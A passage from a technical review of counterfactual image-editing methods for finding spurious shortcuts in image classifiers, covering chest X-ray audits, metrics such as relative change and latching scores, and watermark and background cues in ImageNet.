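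Auditors can also check whether an edit changed something it should have left alone. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, did this with separate networks that predict the beam direction, the patient's sex and age, and whether there is fluid around the lungs. After their generator, RadCF, switched the beam direction, the networks found the intended direction in 99.6% of films and the original sex in 94.8%. The result for fluid matched the original in only 72.6%, compared with 80.7% after edits to sex and 82.7% after edits to age. Some of the mismatches must be ordinary errors by the fluid network, but the lower figure after a change of beam direction suggests either that the generator also altered the fluid or that the fluid network relies on beam direction. This check is limited because the checking networks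 can learn shortcuts too.

A balanced comparison classifier, like the one Weng and colleagues used, removes the need to find out what else the edit changed. In the invented example, suppose the balanced classifier ignores pacemakers and its output falls by 0.05 for each 0.01 change in the heart ratio. Its output then drops by 0.25 on the faulty edit. Subtracting this from the biased classifier's drop of 0.30 leaves 0.05 for the pacemaker, half the true effect. If both classifiers responded to the heart in exactly the same way, the subtraction would give the correct 0.10.

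Xing and colleagues extended the comparison to ten levels of bias. They trained a classifier for fluid around the lungs at each level, increasing the correlation between beam direction and the diagnosis in the training data, then switched the direction in the test films. The prediction changed for 11% of films with the unbiased classifier and 47% with the most biased one, and the share rose almost steadily in between. The AUROC on real films stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 and did not reveal the problem. If the edits also changed the fluid, that would presumably affect all ten classifiers, so it cannot easily explain the increase from 11% to 47%, though it could explain much of the 11%.

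With these replies, an auditor can manage the entanglement argument by training comparison classifiers or drawing reliable masks. Without either, an effect of 0.30 from a generated edit is weak evidence about the pacemaker's effect. Xing and colleagues also acknowledge assuming that no unrecorded factor influences both the image and the attributes they edit, and no check removes this assumption.

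### When the entanglement is the finding

Some researchers look for the same unwanted changes on purpose. Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging*, asked whether an image generator could reveal unknown properties of its training data. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, on 170,333 chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection, each paired with a sentence giving the patient's age, race, sex and findings. They then edited X-rays with LANCE by changing the accompanying sentence.

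When the new sentence described a patient without an enlarged heart, the model also removed the pacemaker but left other devices in place. The model had therefore linked enlarged hearts to pacemakers. A table of the labels could not have shown this, because the labels have only a general entry for "support devices". The link is medically plausible, since doctors often implant pacemakers in patients with enlarged hearts and long-term pacing can itself enlarge the heart. But patients also get pacemakers for other reasons, so making the heart smaller should not remove the pacemaker.

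The vanished pacemaker is informative for someone studying the dataset. The generator learned about chest X-rays mainly from this collection, so the features it changes together suggest which features occur together in the films. The experiment included no classifier, so it does not show whether any classifier would use pacemakers. Someone auditing a classifier needs the generator to change only one feature, so that the classifier's response can be attributed to that change. If a pacemaker also vanishes, the response could be due to either change. RadEdit's keep mask would help the auditor, but it would have hidden the relationship that Kumar and colleagues found.

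Kumar and colleagues support their finding with example images and don't report how often the pacemaker disappeared. They measure the quality of the edits, such as how closely the edited film resembles the original. The finding is best treated as a hypothesis about MIMIC-CXR. One could check it without a generator by labeling pacemakers in a sample of real films and counting how many appear with and without an enlarged heart.

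The check is worthwhile because entanglement doesn't always come from the data. Text-guided diffusion models usually predict the noise twice, once with the description and once without, and exaggerate the difference so that the image matches the description more closely. This is called classifier-free guidance. If c is the description and ω the strength of the guidance, the model in effect draws images from

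$$p^{\omega}(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\, p(c \mid x)^{\omega}.$$

*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2025) shows that using one guidance strength, ω, for the whole description also exaggerates attributes that should stay the same. Suppose an auditor wants to remove a disease from a woman's X-ray, and the description still includes "female". Two candidate images remove the disease equally well, but the probability of "female" is 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. With ω = 1, the description gives the first 1.5 times the weight of the second. With ω = 3, the ratio is 1.5³, or about 3.4, so the patient tends to look more stereotypically female after an edit meant only to remove the disease.

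Xia and colleagues set a separate guidance strength for each group of attributes, so that it can be high for the disease and low for everything else. This reduces unwanted changes but requires labels for the attributes and a decision about which ones should stay fixed, so it could not have prevented changes to an unlabelled pacemaker. Anyone who treats an entangled edit as evidence about the data should at least repeat it at several guidance strengths.

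### Cues that never appear in an edit

A second problem would remain even if the generator changed only what it should, because many different edits can flip the same decision. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) describes the mapping from an image to its counterfactuals as one-to-many. An audit usually shows one or two of these edits. If none of those shown involves the chest drain, the auditor may be tempted to conclude that the classifier doesn't use it.

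Whether a larger audit would help depends on why the drain is missing. Suppose the search would change the drain in 2% of images, chosen more or less at random. An audit of 50 images would have about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of missing it, and an audit of 200 images about a 2% chance. But if the classifier also uses a text marker that is always easier to change, the search will change the marker instead of the drain every time, however many images the audit includes.

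Some cues may not appear in the edits because the generator cannot produce them. ACE's noise filter, for example, would probably remove the compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues found to influence classifiers.

The main reply is to generate several edits per image and force them to differ, as the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer does with its lock. Bender and colleagues compared it with three other methods by scoring how much two edits of the same image differed, from 0 for the same change to 1 for unrelated changes.

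| Dataset | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | Smooth Counterfactual Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| CelebA, hair | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| CelebA, smile with watermark | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Squares | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |

On the watermarked faces, the older methods made nearly the same change each time they were run. An auditor who reran one of them and got the same result would have learned almost nothing about other cues. The lock raises the score on every dataset, but only to about a third on the watermarked faces and Camelyon17.

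Locking also can't be repeated for long. The method found at most two distinct edits per image, so it could miss a third cue that the classifier uses. Once the lock blocks the main cue, the next edit has to change something else, even if the classifier barely responds to it. A second edit is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier relies on the feature it changes.

Cue-flipping edits can miss shortcuts for a related reason. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.9 if a film shows a marker, a drain or both, and 0.1 if it shows neither. On a film with both, removing only the drain or only the marker leaves the output at 0.9, so each test suggests that the classifier ignores the cue. To detect the shortcut, an auditor would have to remove both cues or use films that contain only one. More varied edits and combined tests reduce the number of cues that go unnoticed, but they can't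 rule out reliance on a cue that no edit changed.

### One black box explained by another

The most general objection is that a generator is itself a large network that nobody fully understands. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, a preprint from September 2026, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues argue that an edit may reflect the classifier, what the generator has learned a normal image looks like, or a quirk of the search, and that the auditor can't easily tell which. They propose a method that doesn't use a generator.

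It uses an existing tool called ReX to find the pixels that a classifier needs for its answer. ReX divides an image into four parts, covers different combinations of them with a flat value, and records which combinations leave the answer unchanged. It then divides the important parts further and repeats the process from many random starting divisions. This gives a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the answer. A stricter version, the "complete explanation", also requires that covering these pixels in the original image changes the answer.

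To edit an image that the classifier calls healthy, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Run ReX beforehand on the training images that the classifier calls diseased, and store the pixels it finds.
2. Find the diseased image that is closest to the healthy one, pixel by pixel.
3. Collect the brightness values of that image's stored pixels.
4. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the location of those pixels in the diseased one.
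5. Shift each pixel in the rectangle towards the nearest collected value, a little further each time, until the classifier's answer changes or the image has changed too much. If this fails, try a larger rectangle.
6. Smooth the outline of the changed area.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images that the classifiers had labeled negative, some of them wrongly. They counted an edit as successful if it changed the classifier's prediction and stayed within a given distance of the original. The version with complete explanations succeeded for 85% of the brain scans within a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference, and for 67% of the skin images within 0.48. At small distances, it did better than a GAN and a diffusion model built for medical counterfactuals.

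The GAN changed the classifier's prediction for most brain scans, but its images were far from the originals and very similar to each other. On the skin images, the GAN and the diffusion model both overtook the new method once Kelly and colleagues allowed larger changes, mostly by altering the image substantially. In some cases, the diffusion model produced an image of a completely different sample.

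These results show that the edits are small and local, as designed, but not that they identify the right cue, because Kelly and colleagues did not test the method on a classifier with a planted cue. They leave the question of whether clinicians find the images useful to future work.

Without the generator, there is also no check that the edits are realistic. Kelly and colleagues accept this because an auditor wants to know what changes the classifier's prediction, even if the change doesn't resemble any disease. But Bender and colleagues found that more of their own method's edits exploited quirks of one network when they left out the diffusion model, and Kelly and colleagues don't report testing whether their edits do the same.

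The edits also reveal less about shape than about brightness. The rectangle takes its brightness values from the diseased image but not their arrangement, so a changed answer shows that certain values in that place are enough to change it. A cue such as the size of an ovarian follicle would be hard to show this way. The method removes the generator's influence, but its results depend on the reference images, the flat value that ReX uses to cover pixels and the choice of rectangle. These are easier to inspect than a network's weights. For cues that an auditor can change by hand, such as a side marker or a colour tint, ordinary image editing also avoids the generator and is simpler.

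Explanations that don't use a generator can also miss shortcuts. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds in training images, then tested heatmaps, scores for named concepts and rankings of influential training images. In a study with 200 people, none of these methods helped participants who had not been told about the cue to notice the problem. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some such explanations may work. Adebayo and colleagues did not test counterfactual images, so their study does not show whether participants would have done better with edited images.

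## Tests on datasets with a planted cue

Both sides of the argument about generators can test a method with a planted cue. Experimenters train a classifier until it depends on the cue, then check whether the counterfactual edits change the cue. If the method misses this known shortcut, an auditor has little reason to trust it to find unknown ones.

The test should report how often the edits change the cue and how often they change the task feature, since a classifier may use both. It should also include weaker correlations between cue and label, as Weng and colleagues' tests of named cues do. If the edits change the cue almost as often for a classifier trained on balanced data, the generator is probably causing those changes.

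Most tests of decision-flipping counterfactuals have used a single strength of correlation between the cue and the label. They have compared either an ordinary classifier with one trained to ignore the cue, or several editing methods with each other.

### Passing an edit to other classifiers

Checking thousands of edits by eye is slow, so Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, use other classifiers to do it. They edit an image to lower the output of one classifier, the base classifier, and record how the edit changes the outputs of the others.

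The edit uses an autoencoder, a network whose encoder E compresses an image into a code z and whose decoder D rebuilds the image from it. If f_b is the base classifier and z₀ the code of the original image, the edited code is

$$z_\lambda = z_0 - \lambda \frac{\partial f_b(D(z_0))}{\partial z}.$$

The algorithm increases λ until the base classifier's output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. For any classifier f, let Δf be its output on the edited image minus its output on the rebuilt original. The relative change of another classifier f₁ is then

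$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\Delta f_1}{\Delta f_b}.$$

If the output of a smile classifier falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and that of an eyebrow classifier falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the relative change is 0.5. A value near 1 means the two outputs fall by about the same amount, 0 means the second doesn't change, and a negative value means it rises. Cohen and colleagues chose this measure over correlation because two outputs can be highly correlated even when one barely changes.

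Cohen and colleagues applied it to 40 existing classifiers for the CelebA attributes, with 400 images per attribute. "Male" and "big nose" are strongly correlated in the labels and in the classifiers' predictions, but the relative change between them was low, so the classifier apparently doesn't use this cue even though it is in the data. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" are only weakly correlated in the labels but had a high relative change, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that the classifier introduced this link itself. However, the 40 classifiers differ only in their last layer, so one edit might change several outputs just because the classifiers share almost all of their internal features.

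#### A shortcut built into the classifier

Nobody knows the right answer for noses, so the researchers also built a classifier with a known shortcut:

$$f_{\text{biased}}(x) = f_{\text{smiling}}(x) + 0.3\, f_{\text{arched eyebrows}}(x).$$

Building the shortcut into the classifier guarantees that the classifier uses it, whereas a classifier trained on data with a planted cue may not use the cue. For one example image, the relative change for eyebrows was 0.01 with the original smile classifier and 0.97 with the biased one, and the eyebrows in the edited face were visibly different.

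The value of 0.97 is a poor guide to how heavily the classifier weights the cue. If the eyebrow output changes by e and the smile output by s, then e / (s + 0.3e) = 0.97, which gives e ≈ 1.4s. The edit therefore changed the eyebrow output more than the smile output, although the eyebrow output has less than a third of the smile output's weight. Cohen and colleagues tried only one weight, so the experiment doesn't show whether the measure rises steadily as the shortcut gets stronger.

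#### Comparing training methods

They then compared normally trained classifiers with classifiers trained to avoid a shortcut. Besides Group DRO, they tested Just Train Twice (JTT) and FLAC. JTT trains a classifier, then trains again with more weight on the images the classifier got wrong. FLAC penalises a classifier for internal features that reveal the cue. They measured the AUROC on test images in which the usual link between cue and label is reversed.

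| Task and second classifier | Training | Relative change | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, water background | ordinary | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| | Group DRO | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| | JTT | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| CelebA hair, male | ordinary | −0.052 | 0.91 |
| | Group DRO | 0.025 | 0.95 |
| CelebA hair, male (FLAC's set-up) | ordinary | −0.081 | 0.77 |
| | FLAC, medium strength | −0.039 | 0.93 |
| | FLAC, high strength | −0.051 | 0.92 |

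Within each set-up, ranking the classifiers from smallest to largest absolute relative change gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest AUROC. The paper's abstract reports detecting a reduction in spurious correlations for all three methods, but JTT did worse than ordinary training on both measures. The difference between the two strengths of FLAC is within the margin of error.

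The absolute values are harder to interpret. Ordinary training on CelebA typically produces a strong gender shortcut, yet the edits that made hair less blond barely changed the "male" output. An auditor who saw only −0.052, without the Group DRO classifier for comparison, would probably conclude that gender didn't matter to the classifier.

On Waterbirds, even the Group DRO classifier has a relative change of 0.25. It may still use the background, but there are two other possible causes. The autoencoder was trained on a broad collection of photographs and had trouble altering features of birds. Also, Cohen and colleagues trained the second classifier, which is meant to recognise water, on the Waterbirds images. If those images had the usual link between bird and background, this classifier could have learned to recognise waterbirds instead, and an edit that changed only the bird would then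 change its output. Cohen and colleagues describe this kind of error in general terms and suggest using several classifiers for the same concept, each trained on different data.

### A generator for each classifier

Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, also compared ordinary training with Group DRO, but trained a new generator for each classifier. The generator is a CycleGAN, as in the COVID-19 audit, but its training also uses the frozen classifier to push the edited image towards the opposite diagnosis.

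Their Spurious Correlation Latching Score is

$$\text{SCLS} = \lvert d(x) - d(x_{cf}) \rvert,$$

where d is a separate network that detects the cue, x the original X-ray and x_cf the edited one. A score near 1 means that the edit added or removed the cue, and a score near 0 means that it left the cue alone.

For one experiment, the researchers drew a black dot with a radius of 9 pixels in the centre of most pneumonia X-rays and about 10% of healthy ones. The paper reports that 90% of sick patients had the dot, but its group sizes (5,413 with and 1,526 without) give 78%. The other experiment was on pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, and used X-rays selected so that 91% of sick patients and 9% of healthy ones had medical devices such as pacemakers.

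| | Dot, ordinary | Dot, Group DRO | Devices, ordinary | Devices, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latching score | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Change in the classifier's own output | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| AUROC of the cue detector | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The latching score divided by the change in the classifier's output is roughly comparable to the relative change. For the dot, this ratio is 0.88 with ordinary training and 0.13 with Group DRO, a much wider gap than Cohen and colleagues found on Waterbirds. Measures of image similarity were almost the same for both classifiers, so they would not have revealed the shortcut.

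This comparison is a good answer to the objection that the edits only reflect the generator's training data. Both generators learned from the same skewed images, in which most sick patients had the dot. If the data alone had determined the edits, both generators would have changed the dot. The generator trained with the Group DRO classifier mostly left it in place, so the difference must come largely from the classifier.

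The latching score covers only the cue. Kumar and colleagues show example images in which the Group DRO edits change the lungs, but they give no corresponding score for the disease. The device results are also less certain than the dot results because the device detector is weaker. The detector may have learned to associate devices with fluid, in which case removing the fluid would raise the latching score.

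### Which feature changes most

The tests of the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) do compare the cue with the task feature. Bender and colleagues first work out which of the two features dominates the classifier's decisions, and how often. They then count how often that feature changes more than the other in the edits, and call the ratio the dominant rate:

$$\text{dominant rate} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}.$$

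Suppose a classifier follows the background in 90 of 100 images where background and square disagree. If the background changes most in 45 of 100 edits, the dominant rate is 45/90, or 50%. The rate would exceed 100% if the background changed most in more than 90 edits. In the datasets below, the dominant feature is presumably the planted cue, since the classifiers had learned the shortcut.

| Dataset and classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
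|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, ResNet-18 | 36.7% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 103.9% |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-18 | 12.8% | 2.1% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| CelebA smile with watermark, ResNet-18 | 70.0% | 74.7% | 86.6% | 81.7% |
| CelebA smile with watermark, vision transformer | 100.0% | 87.5% | 91.7% | 100.0% |

None of DiME's successful edits on Squares changed the background more than the square. As in the earlier calculation with pixel penalties, an auditor using these edits would have missed that the classifier relies on the background. A large uniform background is about as simple as a cue can be, so a method's failure to reveal a shortcut is poor evidence that the classifier has none.

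The older methods do much better on the watermark, which covers few pixels. But the rate includes only edits that flipped the classifier's answer, and ACE flipped it for 34% of the faces, compared with 94% for SCE. The watermark would also have been hard to pick out in DiME's edits, where the other features changed on average about 96% as much as the one that changed most, compared with 28% for SCE.

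The rankings also vary between experiments. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newly trained classifiers and a revised score that also penalises rates above 100%. ACE's score on Camelyon17 rose to 93.9%, above SCE's 76.4%. The new formula can't explain the rise, because it leaves ratios below 1 unchanged. FastDiME averaged 55.3% on Squares over four runs, with a standard deviation of 43.6 points. Many of the scores for the slower methods come from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little. SCE scores higher than DiME and ACE on Squares in both papers.

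### Counting flips over many images

Watermarks often appear in only a small share of images, so an auditor who looks at a few edits may never see one. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, count over a whole dataset instead. A segmentation model divides each image into labelled regions, such as "grass" or "sky". The method then edits one region at a time, by blurring it, shifting its colour or filling it in with a generator, and records whether the classifier's answer changes. For a label l, the count is

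$$\text{CoF}(l) = \sum_{x=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m_x} \mathbf{1}\big(\text{label}(S_x^j) = l \;\wedge\; g(i_x, S_x^j) \neq c_x\big),$$

where S_x^j is region j of image i_x, c_x the classifier's original answer and g its answer after the edit. There is no search for a smallest change, so the method can't get stuck, but it can find only cues that the segmentation model can label.

In the first test, each handwritten digit had its own background colour. Changing the background to the next digit's colour flipped the classifier's answer, and the background accounted for all the flips in every class. Another test used photographs of actions, and all the training images of climbing showed natural rock. Blurring the rock caused 46.2% of the flips for that class, and blurring trees caused 11.7%. The classifier's accuracy was 99% on the training images but 21% on test images with other surroundings, which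 confirms that it had learned to rely on the surroundings.

The hardest test used ImageNet photographs of horses and zebras. Hinns and Martens added watermarks to 10% of the horse images, about 5% of the training set. Over all images, editing trees changed the classifier's answer most often (5.3%), followed by grass (4.6%), while the watermark came seventh (1.2%). Objects that appear in more images can change more answers, so Hinns and Martens also calculated how often editing a region changed the answer when that region was present. The watermark then came first (24.5%), followed by banners (23.8%) and rocks (21.7%).

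An auditor who didn't know about the watermark would have little reason to pick it out of that list. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers filled in the watermarks with a generator and blurred most other regions. They don't report the same table for a classifier trained without watermarks, which would show how many flips to expect from edits like these. The general segmentation model has no label for watermarks, so they had to run a second model with the prompt "watermark".

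### Classifiers built on CLIP and DINO

Many classifiers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images for use in many tasks. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions, and Meta trained the DINO models on images without labels. A developer can keep such a model fixed and train a single layer, called a linear probe, on its output.

Using a pretrained model doesn't protect the developer from shortcuts. In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) trained a probe on CLIP to recognise blond hair, using faces in which gender matched hair colour in 98% of cases. Its average group accuracy was 55.0%, while a much smaller network trained from scratch on the same kind of data reached 74.3%.

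SCE can't be used on such a probe, according to Bender and Morik, because its surrogate has to start from random weights. Their own method, DiDAE, edits the foundation model's internal representation of an image, z, instead of searching through pixels. It uses a dictionary of directions v_k, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept, and changes one coefficient at a time:

$$z' = z + (c_k' - c_k)\, v_k.$$

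c_k measures how strongly concept k is present. In the later version by Bender, Kunz and colleagues, c_k′ is the highest or lowest value in a set of validation images. A diffusion model then turns z′ back into an image. Because DiDAE does not search, it produced about 48 edits per second on Squares, compared with 0.02 for SCE.

On the CLIP probe, 49% of faces received an edit that flipped both the probe and an independently trained imitation of it, compared with 10.5% to 11.5% for DiME, ACE and FastDiME. On an ordinary network, SCE reached 92% and DiDAE 42%. The later paper gives one reason for this gap. If a classifier uses both hair and gender, changing only the hair leaves gender as evidence for the original answer, so whether the answer flips is a matter of chance. A method that changes both flips more answers, but its edits reveal less about which feature mattered.

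#### Ranking thousands of directions

A dictionary for natural images can have thousands of directions, and only a few will matter to a given classifier. Bender and colleagues use DiDAE to rank them:

1. Fit a simple imitation of the classifier that uses as few directions as possible, and keep those directions as candidates.
2. For each image and candidate, calculate whether the edit would flip the imitation.
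3. Generate the edits that pass and show them to the real classifier.
4. Count a flip only if the intended concept also changed in the generated picture.

One test used a probe that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, with a shortcut planted by filtering the training images so that water jets went with fireboats. The water-jet direction ranked first among 6,144 directions. It flipped the imitation's prediction 444 times and the real classifier's 109 times, and 92 of those flips passed the final check. A direction automatically named "hertfordshire" had the second most flips in the imitation, 309, but only 4 passed. An auditor who had not generated the pictures would have wasted time on it.

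In another test, each picture contained about four of 1,000 three-digit numbers. The label depended on the number 128, and the planted cue was 713. The directions for these two numbers ranked highest, and every other direction scored zero. On photographs of crocodiles and lizards with misleading surroundings, two pairs of directions for the animals ranked above three for the surroundings. Both rankings include the task feature as well as the cue, so the auditor can see that the classifier uses both.

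### What the researchers knew in advance

All of these experiments used knowledge of the cue to make their measurements. Kumar and colleagues trained a detector for the dot, Cohen and colleagues trained classifiers for water and land, and Hinns and Martens told the segmentation model what to look for. Bender and colleagues planted the water jets using the dictionary's own water-jet direction, so the cue had to be in the dictionary. They call the result a check of the ranking, not a discovery. In a real audit, a person has to notice the change and recognise it as a shortcut, and none of these papers tested whether people who didn't know the cue could do this. Bender and colleagues list a blinded study with people as future work.

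Most of the cues were also easy to draw and describe, such as a black dot, a tag in a corner or a uniform background. The evidence is weaker for gender in the hair-colour task and for the colour cast of a hospital's slides. Automatic scores can also be misleading for these two cues. Bender and colleagues warn that an edit with no visible meaning can score well if it fools the classifier, the model that imitates it and the network that evaluates the edit. They therefore trust the classifier's accuracy after retraining on the edits more than any of these scores.

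Bender and colleagues also ranked the directions for a probe on DINOv3 that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, trained on ImageNet photographs without a planted cue. Directions for rail tracks and graffiti ranked behind one for the car body. Earlier research had reported graffiti as a spurious cue for freight cars, but not tracks. The images generated for the track direction showed a view down a receding track, often with no car, and the probe classified the empty track as a freight car. The first author judged which directions were spurious. Many of the edits rebuilt the whole scene, so they don't isolate the effect of the tracks. On real photographs with tracks, the probe misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars. The probe may well respond to tracks, but they seldom cause errors when there is a car in the picture.

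## Background and watermark cues in ImageNet classifiers

A method that recovers a planted cue may still fail on a dataset whose cues nobody knows. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and no one has listed everything in its photographs besides the labelled objects. A group at the University of Tübingen looked for shortcuts in ImageNet, first by editing images towards a chosen class and later by screening every class. The group also tested its findings on real photographs, which few of the medical audits did on a large scale.

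### Watermarks on Granny Smith apples

Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, edited photographs without a generator. Their search looks for the image x within a distance ε of the original x₀ that has the highest probability for the target class k:

$$\max_{x \in [0,1]^d} \log p(k \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_p \le \epsilon.$$

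Only the classifier guides this search, so the edits can't reflect what a generator has learned. However, the classifier has to be adversarially robust, meaning it was trained on images altered to mislead it. With an ordinary classifier, the search raises the probability without meaningful visible change. Robust training also lowers accuracy. The robust ResNet-50 in these experiments classified 57.5% of test images correctly, compared with 76.0% for an ordinary one.

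The exponent p determines how widely the search spreads its changes. Suppose n pixels affect the score equally. Spreading the allowed change over all of them then raises the score n^(1−1/p) times as much as changing a single pixel. For 1,000 pixels, this factor is 1 with p = 1, 10 with p = 1.5, and about 32 with p = 2. The search therefore makes small changes all over the picture, including the background, with p = 2, and gives a few pixels extreme colours with p = 1. Boreiko and colleagues chose p = 1.5. In their study, 18 machine learning researchers rated 38% of these edits as realistic, compared with 34% for p = 2 and 24% for p = 1.

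Shapes that looked like lettering kept appearing in images edited toward the class "Granny Smith", a green apple. After one such edit, the classifier called a bell pepper a Granny Smith with 94% probability. The researchers suspected watermarks, so they looked through the class's 1,300 training images and found 90 with a watermark, 53 of them from the stock-photo agency iStockphoto. Other classes contain watermarked images too, but only Granny Smith seemed to have so many with the same watermark.

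This count shows that the cue is in the data. To test whether classifiers use it, Boreiko and colleagues added an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to the test images. Precision in the table below is the share of "Granny Smith" predictions that are correct.

| Classifier | Accuracy without and with the watermark | Precision without and with the watermark | Wrong "Granny Smith" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
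| robust ResNet-50 | 57.5%, 50.4% | 61.1%, 43.8% | 14, 27 |
| ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0%, 62.3% | 90.3%, 53.2% | 3, 22 |
| EfficientNet-B7 (Noisy Student) | 86.6%, 84.1% | 90.3%, 68.3% | 3, 13 |

The counts in the last column follow from the paper's percentages, which fit a test set with 30 images per class, or 30,000 in total. The paper doesn't list the counts itself. With the watermark, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified about 4,100 fewer images correctly. If these errors had been spread evenly, it would have wrongly predicted each class about four more times, but it wrongly predicted Granny Smith 19 more times. EfficientNet-B7 classified only about 750 fewer images correctly, less than one per class, but wrongly predicted Granny Smith ten more times.

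The watermark therefore pushes classifiers towards "Granny Smith", but only weakly. The ordinary ResNet-50 gave that label to just 22 of about 30,000 watermarked images of other things. The shortcut probably matters mostly for pictures that already look a little like a green apple, such as the bell pepper. Most of the lost accuracy has a different cause. Boreiko and colleagues point out that the watermark's lines resemble features of other classes, such as bows, safety pins and reels.

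They also suggest, from the EfficientNet result, that JFT-300M, a private image dataset used to train the network, contains the same watermarks. But the network was also trained on ImageNet, which would be enough to explain the result.

Edits towards "white shark" often contained a grid. When the search started from a photograph of a coral reef, it drew a shark for the target "tiger shark" but only a grid for "white shark". Many training images of white sharks show parts of the cage that protects the photographer. The search found this cue without using any pictures of white sharks. Edits towards "tench", a freshwater fish, sometimes contained fingers or faces, because anglers often pose with their catch. Researchers already knew about this association. The evidence for the shark and tench cues comes only from the edits and the training images, as neither cue was tested the way the watermark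 was.

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) presented DVCE, the diffusion method with the cone projection, which can edit images for any ImageNet classifier. But a person still had to choose a target class and notice anything odd in the edits.

### Screening all 1,000 classes

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) made the search for spurious features systematic. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to produce the class label when the object is absent. For example, a classifier may use bird feeders as extra evidence for hummingbirds without harm, but the feature is harmful if the classifier labels an empty feeder "hummingbird". The ordinary test set is unlikely to reveal this error because its feeders appear with hummingbirds.

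Two classes can also share a cue. Both fireboats and fountains produce water jets, but the jets are more common in the training images of fireboats, so classifiers label many fountains "fireboat". This error does lower accuracy on the ordinary test set.

The screening starts from a robust ResNet-50 and works as follows:

1. For each class, split the classifier's score into the contributions of the 2,048 neurons in the layer before the output.
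2. Apply principal component analysis to these contributions over the training images of the class. Each component is a combination of neurons whose contributions vary together from image to image.
3. For each of the 128 components that vary most, start from a plain grey image and change its pixels, within a fixed distance, to increase the component as much as possible.
4. Keep the ten components whose generated images get the highest probability for the class.
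5. Show a person these ten images, along with the five training images in which each component is strongest and heatmaps for all of them.

The components add up to the score. If α_l(x) is the contribution of component l to the score f_k(x) of class k, then

$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_l(x),$$

where c_k is the same for every image. Suppose some hummingbird photographs show a feeder and others don't. The neurons that respond to feeders then vary together across the class, so they tend to end up in the same component. One component for hummingbirds did correspond to feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training images, and parts of a feeder appear in another 15%.

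The search in step 3 starts from a grey image instead of a photograph, so its results are not counterfactual images. Neuhaus and colleagues chose grey to give the search no existing content to build on. If the search produces an image of a feeder without a bird and the classifier still assigns "hummingbird" a high probability, the feeder alone may be enough for that prediction.

The labeller, a machine learning researcher, marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the object, the five training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. The labeller marked 337 of the roughly 10,000 components. A second person reviewed these and rejected 15, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

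These numbers do not estimate how many cues ImageNet contains, because the second person reviewed only the components that the first had marked. The counts also depend on the criteria. Singla and Feizi had earlier reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes, using single neurons instead of components and a majority vote of five people. Their criteria were weaker, and they counted any spurious feature, not only harmful ones. Even so, they found none in 46 of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues later studied in detail, including "hummingbird", "freight car" and "koala".

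### Photographs that show only the cue

An image generated from a grey starting image can suggest a spurious cue, but someone has to interpret it, and it comes from a robust classifier that few people would use in practice. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore looked for real photographs that contain the cue without the object. They ranked the nine million photographs in OpenImages, another public collection, by the strength of the spurious component, then checked the top 625 that the robust classifier had assigned to the class. They kept a photograph only if the object was absent and three ordinary classifiers (a ResNeXt, an EfficientNet and a ConvNeXt) also assigned it to the class. The number of photographs kept ranged from 77 for "hummingbird" to 179 for "freight car".

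All four classifiers label the photographs of graffiti on walls "freight car" and those of plants "koala". They also label two photographs of a bee on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

This test provides evidence of the shortcut beyond a suggestive picture. It doesn't use a generator, so the result can't be due to an edit that changed something else in the image. Networks with different designs make the same mistake, so the shortcut isn't limited to the robust classifier. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the training images are the main cause.

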